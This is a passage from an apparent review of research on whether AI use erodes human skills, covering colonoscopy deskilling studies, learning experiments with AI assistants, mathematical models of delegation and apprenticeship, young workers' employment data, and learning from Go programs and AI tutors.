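The patients before and after were different people. Women made up 62% of the first group and 55% of the second. Because men were more likely to have adenomas, the second group should have had the higher detection rate, which makes the result harder to dismiss. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found a fall. A bigger worry is that, as Zhou notes, the paper does not make clear whether the later patients who went without the software were assigned at random. If staff steered patients who seemed likely to have growths towards the software, the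 detection rate without it would drop even if the doctors' skills had not changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season or some other trend could have played a part.

The study also did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking. If they had begun to rush the unassisted examinations, they would have found less because they were making less effort, and a reminder might have been enough to correct that.

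Some other measures did not clearly fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, proportionally about as much as the detection rate, although this could be due to chance. The figures for dangerous growths support the critics better. Doctors found advanced adenomas at almost exactly the same rate as before, and they found cancers in eight patients after the change and six before. Such growths are rare, however, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

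In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging what they find. They regarded this shift as harmless as long as hospitals maintain the skills that doctors need when the software fails. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed proper trials.

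Two later studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a Japanese hospital for three years after it installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 patients from each kind of room. Detection in the rooms without the software did not fall over time, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a "reassuring signal". But three years of extra experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

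But in the Japanese study, doctors without the software found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers, according to the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the harm happens while the software is on and would presumably end when it is turned off.

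The closest thing to a withdrawal trial took place in Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

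| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software. After it was removed, they performed about as well as they had before they got it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it.

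That explanation is possible, but the trial could not test it. Nobody measured how the Norwegian doctors performed without the software during the middle phase, so their skill may have dipped and recovered or never dipped at all. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software and may hardly have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The results make a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate look unlikely, but the trial could have missed a smaller one.

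The evidence on experts consists of one disputed decline in skill and two studies that found no decline. Doctors worry more than these results warrant. In an American survey that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

### Learning with an assistant

The evidence that AI can stop people learning is stronger, because experimenters have chosen at random who uses it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that tested how well programmers learned an unfamiliar tool. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year (Anthropic, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills*, 2026). None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several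 jobs at once. They built two features with it and then took a quiz.

Half the engineers could consult a chat assistant, while the rest had only web searches and documentation. The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, according to Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter. This is the skill an engineer would need most when checking an AI's work. The typical engineer took about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

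Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant, three of which preserved learning. Some participants let it write code and then asked follow-up questions until they understood the result. Others asked for an explanation along with the code. A third group asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that this third group scored above 65%, so they did about as well as people without AI. Participants who handed over the whole task learned little about the library.

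These results don't show that workers can protect a skill just by asking for explanations. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been better or keener learners to begin with. The groups were also small, with 26 people spread over six patterns, or about four per pattern.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment that did assign nearly 1,000 pupils different kinds of help, at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. According to PsyPost, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot that would give them answers, some with a version that gave hints, and some without AI. All of them then took an exam without AI.

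*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that, during practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, and the tutor group did about as well as them. The guided tutor therefore prevented the harm, but the gain during practice did not carry over to the exam. Pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Learners who don't notice they lack a skill have little reason to ask for more practice.

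People can do worse after losing AI assistance even when they have had no time to forget anything. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, some people had an AI assistant while they solved 12 fraction problems. The experimenters then removed it without warning and set three more problems. These people solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the AI, and skipped nearly twice as many. In a second experiment, the researchers excluded some people based on a pretest and gave both groups a similar screen layout. The gap was smaller, with 71% solved by the group that had lost the AI and 77% by the other group.

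Adults who learned fractions at school did not lose the skill in about ten minutes of using AI. The people who worked without AI had just warmed up on 12 problems, and those who had used it may have been reluctant to start working hard once it was gone. Liu and colleagues emphasize this loss of persistence. It could become serious if it built up over years, but they did not test whether it would, or whether another 12 problems without AI would have closed the gap between the groups.

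Several trials from the second half of 2026 also tested people after taking the AI away:

- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. They chose whether to ask, so they may have been slower from the start.
- In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI helped people play a board game but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Those who did best with the AI tended to do worse alone. People who often explained their reasoning to the AI did better afterwards.
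- *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after the AI was gone, and a modest benefit for less educated participants. But the follow-up questions were about the task they had just finished, so remembering the AI's answers would have helped.

None of these experiments measured recovery. The logic-puzzle experiment had only one phase without AI after the help ended, and a second such phase would have shown whether the slower group caught up. Short follow-ups are common. A table in *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of the field, lists several experiments in which researchers measured the outcome immediately or within the same session.

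### Skills that remained when the AI went down

Some people do learn from working with AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support workers whose AI assistant suggested replies to customers. When the assistant went down, workers who had been using it kept part of their gains. Tsipursky contrasts what seems to be the same study with the Turkish one, and says that inexperienced employees retained what they had learned.

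The difference may come from how people used the help. A pupil can copy a solution without understanding it, but a support worker has to read a suggested reply before sending it to a customer who may reply in turn. Over several months, a beginner would see many examples of how to handle a complaint, much as an apprentice does by watching a good colleague. However, firms that need fewer beginners may offer that chance to fewer people.

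AI does not always teach people who are new to a task. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants ChatGPT for data-science tasks outside their training. The 573 participants included a control group. Consultants with ChatGPT did better on the tasks, but they were no better at answering technical questions afterwards without it.

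Research on calculators gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that pupils who used calculators became better at arithmetic operations and problem-solving. But a calculator leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can take over the whole problem. In the newer experiments, the harmless tools were those that, like a calculator, left part of the thinking to the learner.

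The outages are good evidence that a skill can survive a short interruption in AI help. They are weaker evidence about delegation, because the support workers talked to customers throughout. The workers also gained the skill while using the AI, so their case does not show what happens to an expert who stops practising for years.

### A model in which dependency becomes permanent

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that people who delegate enough to AI could lose a skill irreversibly. Their mathematical model follows two quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. H is human capability, and D is the share of the work that people delegate. If everyone behaves alike, the equations are:

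dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation describes how people's skill changes as they learn and forget. They learn at a rate α (alpha), but only from work they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. Because the equation includes a small number ε (epsilon), even people with no skill can learn a little. People forget at a rate β (beta) as they delegate.

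In the second equation, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a rate that depends on γ (gamma). They also delegate more when others do, and δ (delta) measures this effect. The two equations form a feedback loop, since delegation reduces people's capability, which makes the AI look more attractive.

Suppose people start with a capability of 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their work. With Park and colleagues' standard values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, ε = 0.01, and γ and δ both 0.5), the outcome depends on how good the AI is (K). If K is 0.7, people gradually stop delegating and their capability rises towards 1. If K is 0.9, after eight steps they delegate about a fifth of their work and their capability has risen slightly, to 0.82, so nothing seems wrong. By step 20, they delegate more than 90% and their capability has fallen to about 0.72. It falls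 to about 0.3 by step 50 and 0.07 by step 100.

There is a threshold between those two values of K at which a slightly better AI leads to a completely different outcome. Its position depends on the starting point and the other assumptions. In Park and colleagues' fuller simulations, which include random variation and let AI take on only some of the work, the threshold is near 0.85. Average capability ends up above 0.8 when K is below 0.8, but at only 0.16 when K is 0.9.

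These equations do not justify calling the collapse "irreversible". If the AI disappears at step 100, D becomes zero and only the learning term remains. Capability then climbs back to 0.8 in about 77 steps, less time than it took to collapse. Even a population starting from zero would reach 0.5 in about 92 steps. Park and colleagues give 2,000 steps for that recovery in one place, and recovery times of 28 to 78 steps in another. The 2,000 figure seems to be based on people continuing to learn at their very slow initial pace, but in the equation they learn faster as their skill returns.

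The habit of delegating does last in the model. As long as the AI is available and far better than they are, people who try to take the work back will soon hand it over again. That could be a serious trap, but a society could get out of it by deciding to practise. The model's simulations of compulsory practice support this, though the benefit was limited. With K at 0.9, making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full competence.

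The data behind the model do not show that the loss of skill is permanent either. To estimate β, Park and colleagues took one reported decline from each of several fields and calculated the constant rate of forgetting that would produce it. For colonoscopy, a relative fall of 21% over 12 weeks gives about 2% a week. Any decline would have yielded some value of β, so the calculation cannot show that the equations are right. If the Polish doctors had kept losing skill at that rate for a year, they would have found adenomas in only about 10% of patients. The Japanese doctors showed no decline in three years.

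Some of the figures also do not measure forgetting. The 17% figure for the Turkish pupils reflects their having learned less than their classmates in the first place, rather than the loss of a skill they once had. Park and colleagues say that pupils with the guided tutor "recovered fully", but those pupils had no measured loss to recover from. The aviation calculation counts a task that 38% of pilots failed as a 38% loss of capability, although a pilot can fail a test after only a slight decline.

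The largest data set consists of mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model closely reproduces 102 scores when internet use stands in for delegation. But internet use is a poor measure of how much work people hand to AI, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the match does not prove that technology caused the decline. The model's learning rate is also strangely slow if its time unit is a year, as the dates suggest. A population with no mathematical ability would need about 350 years without technology to reach half of full competence, whereas children make a lot of progress in ten years of school. The model also leaves out that people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

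Park and colleagues concede that existing evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the lasting collapse, which they call a hypothesis. Even the evidence for the decay rates is thin. By their measure of K, which compares AI and human scores on standard tests, GPT-4 was just over the threshold in March 2023. No collapse has followed, but this does not refute the model, because nobody knows how much time in a real profession one step of the simulation represents.

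A proper test of whether lost skills recover would follow skilled people through years of delegating work to AI, then remove the AI and measure how long they take to return to their old standard. Nobody has done this, so researchers have measured short-term losses but have not tested whether any are permanent. Such a trial is also becoming harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that software developers were increasingly declining to join a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, because they did not want to work without AI. Those who still agree to give it up may be the people who depend on it least, which would make recovery look easier than it is.

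## Apprenticeship when AI does the beginners' work

Beginners have yet to acquire the skills that experienced workers might lose by delegating to AI. In many professions, they learn by doing simple work for someone who knows more. A junior banker fills in financial models and checks documents, and sees how a senior colleague chooses a model and spots what looks wrong. If AI does the simple work, the senior colleague has less reason to hire a junior.

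### The bargain between beginner and expert

Beginners get this kind of training by working hard for less than they could otherwise earn. Enrique Ide, whose model of apprenticeship links automation to slower growth, explains why they can seldom pay for it with money instead. A contract that promises tacit knowledge is hard to enforce, because an outsider can't verify whether the expert has passed it on. Banks also have little reason to lend a beginner the price of the training, since they can't repossess judgement if the borrower defaults.

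Beginners in some professions accept demanding conditions, possibly in exchange for knowledge. Ide cites reports that junior investment bankers routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week, and that the consultancy McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants. Neither figure proves that beginners accept these conditions in order to learn, because firms also use competitive entry to pick out talent, and a famous employer looks good on a CV. But there is separate evidence that beginners learn from being near experts. Emanuel and colleagues studied a large American company that closed its offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, and other firms were more likely to poach them.

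Automation lowers the value of the work beginners can offer in exchange for training. Suppose a place beside an excellent lawyer would add $500,000 to a trainee's lifetime earnings, but the lawyer would be $100,000 better off using software instead. Both would gain if the trainee paid the lawyer $200,000 to keep the place. But the trainee doesn't have the money and can't borrow it, and the software has made the trainee's labour less valuable, so the lawyer buys the software.

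### Ide's model, step by step

People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices are all alike and have no savings. Experts differ in skill, and everyone can see how skilled each expert is, but only those who work with an expert can learn that expert's methods. A novice who works for an expert has exactly that expert's skill in the next period.

To produce anything, an expert needs N routine tasks done. Machines can do I of them better than novices would, and novices do the other N − I, one each. Ide assumes that N − I is greater than 1, so there are too few novices for every expert to have a team. The best experts get the novices, and the rest produce nothing and teach nobody.

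Novices accept lower wages from a more skilled expert because they learn more and so will earn more later. Wages therefore fall as the expert's skill rises, until they reach zero. Beyond that point novices would pay to get in but have no money to do so, so the top experts have more willing novices than places. Ide calls these experts oversubscribed. He treats a zero wage partly as a stand-in for very long hours on a modest salary.

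If machines learn to do one more of the novices' tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. The novices the best experts no longer hire go to work for experts who previously had no team. A made-up example has six novices and six experts with skills of 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10.

| | Each expert needs three novices | Each expert needs two novices |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who teach | 60, 50 | 60, 50, 40 |
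| Skills of the next generation | 60, 60, 60, 50, 50, 50 | 60, 60, 50, 50, 40, 40 |
| Average | 55 | 50 |
| Average one generation later | 60 | 56.7 |
| Average two generations later | 60 | 60 |

All six novices have jobs in both columns. Output rises at once, because three experts are producing instead of two. If each team's output equals its expert's skill, the total goes from 110 to 150, even if the machine is no better than the novice it replaced. But two novices now learn from the third-best expert, when one would have learned from the best and the other from the second best. The next generation is less skilled than it would have been, though still far more skilled than the original six, who averaged 35.

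In the example, automation delays the spread of the best expert's skill by one generation and does no further harm, because nobody can ever be better than 60. Ide gets a lasting loss by assuming that skill has no upper limit and that exceptional experts, though rare, are not too rare. There is then always someone better to copy, and output grows in the long run by a factor of

1 + g = (N − I)^θ

in each period. Here g is the growth rate, and θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1, is larger when exceptional skill is more common. The more novices each expert takes, the faster the best methods spread. If machines take over Δ (delta) more tasks, output t periods later, compared with what it would have been, is

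(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(−(1 − θ)) × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θt)

where m and h are the productivity of machines and novices. The first term is the gain from using better machines, and the second is the gain from the extra experts who can now produce. The third starts at 1 and shrinks in every period, as the effect of worse mentors accumulates.

With the values Ide uses for illustration (N = 2.7, I = 1, Δ = 0.5, θ = 0.5, and machines twice as productive as novices), growth falls from about 30% per period to 10%. Output changes as follows:

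| Periods after automation | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | about the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

Ide's discount rate of about 4% a year suggests that he has periods of about ten years in mind, so people would enjoy the gains for nearly 30 years before the losses overtook them. Whether the earlier gains justify the later losses depends on how much weight people give to later generations. At Ide's rate, total welfare is about 18% lower, even before counting the cost of the machines, but at a high enough rate it would be higher. Nobody has estimated these values for a real profession, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

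The experts automate anyway because they don't bear most of the loss. An oversubscribed expert who replaces a novice with a machine keeps the extra output, while the loss falls on the novice and everyone the novice would later have taught. If novices could pay for their places, the expert would take some of that loss into account.

### When automation helps beginners

Machines also save experts time, which lets them run more projects. An expert who used to run one project with three novices may now run two projects with two novices each, and so teach four. In this example, growth speeds up whenever automation lets the best experts run more than one and a half times as many projects as before, because they then teach more people.

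Ide finds two situations in which this is unlikely. If machines are barely better than novices, they save little of the expert's time. And if the tasks novices still do hold up a project, faster machines don't help much either. A surgeon who must stand beside a trainee for a whole operation can't supervise two operations even if software writes up the notes.

New technology can also create work for beginners. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic, but firms then wanted junior analysts to clean data and check complicated formulas. In the model, this kind of change raises output immediately and speeds up growth, provided that the new tasks are productive enough for every expert to adopt them. Automation also does no harm to training when it takes over tasks from which trainees learned nothing.

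The model also leaves out that a master with fewer trainees may teach each of them better. Ide considers this effect in an extension, where it partly offsets the damage.

### Slower growth and extinction

In Ide's main model, each generation is at least as skilled as the one before, so no skills die out and automation only slows improvement. This is partly because he assumes perfect copying. If some skill were lost in copying, as in Henrich's model, having fewer learners could turn growth into decline. Ide has an extension with imperfect copying, but his main results don't depend on it.

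If experts need fewer than one novice each, however, some novices find no mentor and growth stops. If each expert trained an average of 0.8 successors, and people without a mentor never became experts, about a third of the original number of experts would be left after five generations. The profession would eventually die out if this continued, but it would have plenty of time to notice the decline.

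Ide also assumes that human experts stay in charge throughout, with machines doing routine tasks and people supplying the judgement. If AI supplied the judgement too, there would be no reason in the model to hire novices or keep experts, and the practice would lapse in the ordinary sense.

Ide summarizes two related models that come closer to outright loss. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo (2025) model a single expert and a single novice. The novice can't promise to stay once trained, so the expert teaches gradually and gets cheap labour in the meantime. When AI takes over the beginner's tasks, the expert has less time to recover the cost of teaching, and the apprenticeship may no longer be worth offering. But if AI also makes full expertise more valuable, the novice has a stronger reason to stay and finish, which may save the apprenticeship. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) model the knowledge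 a whole society shares, which erodes as AI agents replace people's own efforts to learn. In Ide's model, by contrast, novices who find a job always learn from somebody.

### Whether firms are hiring fewer beginners

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with or take over. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same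 rate as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

The gap in young workers' employment was 15% in July 2025 and has widened steadily. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an aid.

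A companion summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that young people's employment has fallen in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment has grown in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. This fits the theory of apprenticeship well. If firms want tacit knowledge but no longer need the textbook kind from juniors, they are using up expertise that they have less and less reason to replace.

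These figures are descriptive, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they don't estimate what AI caused. Critics have offered other explanations since the study's first version in 2025. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people, presumably because they are harder to train from a distance. The gap remains after adjusting for both, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

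Other objections are harder to answer. The gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for the education each occupation requires. Some trends had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The sample has few small firms, and Ide cites press reports that some graduates are going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Those graduates would be largely missing from the data even though they had found someone to learn from.

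Another way to look for an effect of AI is to compare firms that adopt it with firms that don't. Ide cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), who found that junior employment fell by 9% at adopting firms relative to the others, with no change for senior staff. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to hire fewer juniors may have been keener to adopt it.

The French evidence points in the same direction. In *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since the end of 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. However, the Banque de France also reports that fewer contracts are ending, and that total employment at firms that use AI intensively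 is not significantly different from employment elsewhere. Hiring may have fallen partly because fewer people are leaving and need replacing. The pattern by occupation is consistent with AI reducing demand for beginners, but anything else that has affected the same occupations since 2022 could also have caused it.

Statistics Canada, by contrast, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a common cause, such as a weak economy, but AI could still have affected hiring in a few occupations, which a broad comparison could easily miss.

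Other Canadian work gives reasons to look beyond AI. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. They thought it unclear whether recent trends reflected AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change, trade tensions with the United States or some mixture. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were finding it harder to get work in highly exposed occupations, but it dates the rise in the risk of unemployment in those occupations from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Royer and Tapp's *The Weakest Link* (2026) shows that the weakness is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% in mid-2026. Few teenagers would have been starting out as programmers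 or accountants.

On balance, it is fairly clear that fewer young people are entering occupations exposed to AI in the United States and France. It is unclear how much of this is due to AI, but the American pattern by age and type of AI use is hard to explain otherwise.

### Who the beginners learn from

None of these studies measures whom young workers learn from, which matters most in Ide's model. Ide looks for indirect evidence in recessions, which also push people into jobs they wouldn't have chosen. Paul Oyer found in 2006 that economists who finished their doctorates in a bad year started at lower-ranked institutions and produced less research. Jaime Arellano-Bover found that people who entered work in hard times had lower skills as adults, and that young workers' skills grew faster at larger firms. First jobs seem to have lasting effects, but recessions differ from automation in many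 ways. So far, the only evidence that AI is moving beginners to worse mentors is anecdotal.

A few years of reduced hiring will not stop a profession from passing on its skills, because someone who is 30 and fully trained today could still be teaching around 2060. The more immediate danger is a shortage of mid-career people about 15 years later, like the shortage of British submarine designers after the gap before the Astute. Firms that cut junior posts in 2023 would notice the shortage only in the late 2030s.

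### Early-career mathematicians

Apprenticeship also depends on beginners believing it will lead to a career. A doctoral student in mathematics accepts years of low pay in the hope of an academic career, and learns the trade largely by working on problems that a supervisor considers hard but manageable. AI systems now solve many such problems, along with some famous ones.

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so they might have been more pessimistic a week later.

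The survey measures expectations, so it doesn't show how many people will leave, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. But expectations can harm a profession even if they turn out to be wrong. In Ide's model, novices compete for places, and the problem is that experts no longer need them. In mathematics, beginners may withdraw first, while their supervisors still want students.

### Paying someone to train

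The most direct remedy is for someone else to pay for the training a beginner can't afford. In Britain, the Construction Industry Training Board has done this since the 1960s by collecting a levy from building firms and paying grants to those that take on apprentices. A firm that trains a bricklayer may lose him to a rival that trains nobody, which is the problem in Garicano and Rayo's model. The levy was meant to solve it by making the rival pay a share. Builders still complain of skill shortages, so the scheme has not solved the problem, though there might have been fewer apprentices without it.

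A similar grant for junior lawyers or programmers would in effect push the wage floor in Ide's model below zero, because an expert would receive money as well as labour for each trainee. But a flat grant would have the least influence on the best experts, who gain the most from replacing novices with machines and whose trainees would learn the most. Ide suggests subsidizing posts that give access to good mentors, supporting training on the model of medical residencies, or taxing or limiting some uses of the tools that automate beginners' work. Each of these requires somebody to judge which mentors are good and which tasks teach something. People in the profession are best placed to judge this, but they would also receive the money.

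## Whether records or AI teachers could restore a lapsed practice

If people hand a practice to AI, the AI will still be able to do the work after the last human practitioner is gone. It doesn't age, people can copy it, and they might ask it to teach them. This is the best reason to expect that a practice delegated to AI would be easier to revive than a craft that died with its makers.

An AI teacher might also prevent the gradual decline in Henrich's model, where copying losses accumulate in a small population. If every generation copied the same unchanging AI, each would fall short of it by about the same amount.

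All this assumes that the AI can teach the practice it performs, and that this is the practice people want to revive. Nobody has yet revived a lapsed practice this way, so the evidence comes from cases where people learned from documents, game-playing programs and AI tutors.

### Building a laser from written instructions

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how British physicists learned to build a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The study came close to testing whether a good archive can make a teacher unnecessary. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

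In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one with a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it.

Collins describes one of the difficulties in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then so long that its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

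The experienced builders did not know everything that mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. But a British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked.

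This was a harsh test of written records, because the laboratories were competing and some authors deliberately left things out. Authors who wanted to help a later generation could write much more. One later article gave scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, but its readers at an American university still began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements. Collins also accepted that somebody could reinvent the laser without reading anything. His study shows that builders still had a lot of work to do after reading the documents, and that they avoided much of it if they had access to a working laser and its owner.

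A film of any working laser would probably have solved the problem of the leads, because it would have shown where the capacitor was even if the person filming had no idea that it mattered. Writers can describe only what they think to mention. But a camera would miss an invisible impurity like the one in the Fogbank story, and a sensor would detect it only if someone had decided to measure it. A simulator given only the circuit diagram would likewise leave out the inductance of the leads. Where people understand the physics, though, they could try thousands of variations on a computer and find out which details matter before building anything.

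An AI system trained on records lacks what they leave out. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that scientific publications omit much of what laboratory workers know, including which approaches failed. They cite a 2016 study in which researchers trained a program on unpublished failed attempts to make chemical compounds. The program then chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. An archive that includes failed attempts may therefore be much more useful than one that keeps only the final method.

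### Learning from machines that surpass people

The best evidence that people can learn from a machine's superior skill comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. From February 2017, professionals could train with a similar program.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position they had KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, choose a move and estimate the chance of winning after its own move and after the player's. They then calculated a Decision Quality Index (DQI):

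DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97.

Average scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The first move in each game that differed from all earlier recorded games improved by about 1.1 points, and other moves improved by about 0.6. These gains are small, but they can add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. The data include no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so the evidence that the programs caused the improvement comes from its timing.

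Players had done more than memorise the program's choices. About 40% of their moves matched KataGo's, but their other moves also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line.

However, these people were already among the best Go players in the world. In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues studied the opening patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games and found that the strongest professionals changed the most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 67% of the opening patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs rate moves without explaining them, so players need great skill to work out why a move is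 good. If they are right, people in a country that had given up Go would learn less from the same software.

AI systems can now supply some of the missing explanation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can justify their actions in English, and *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that seeing an AI's reasoning seems to improve people's decisions. Beginners can't easily tell whether an explanation is correct. In Go, they will lose games if they follow bad advice, but in law and medicine they seldom get such quick feedback.

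### What AI tutors have taught

AI systems have become good at teaching ordinary learners, which is a different task from improving professionals. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,383 students to an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with an expert human tutor, or an hour of unrelated videos. The students took tests without help before and after the hour, on the mathematics and verbal reasoning in the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam.

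Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21). That is about 0.38 standard deviations, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. Overall, the AI and human tutors did equally well within the margin Northcutt and colleagues had set, although the verbal results alone were too uncertain to show this. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session.

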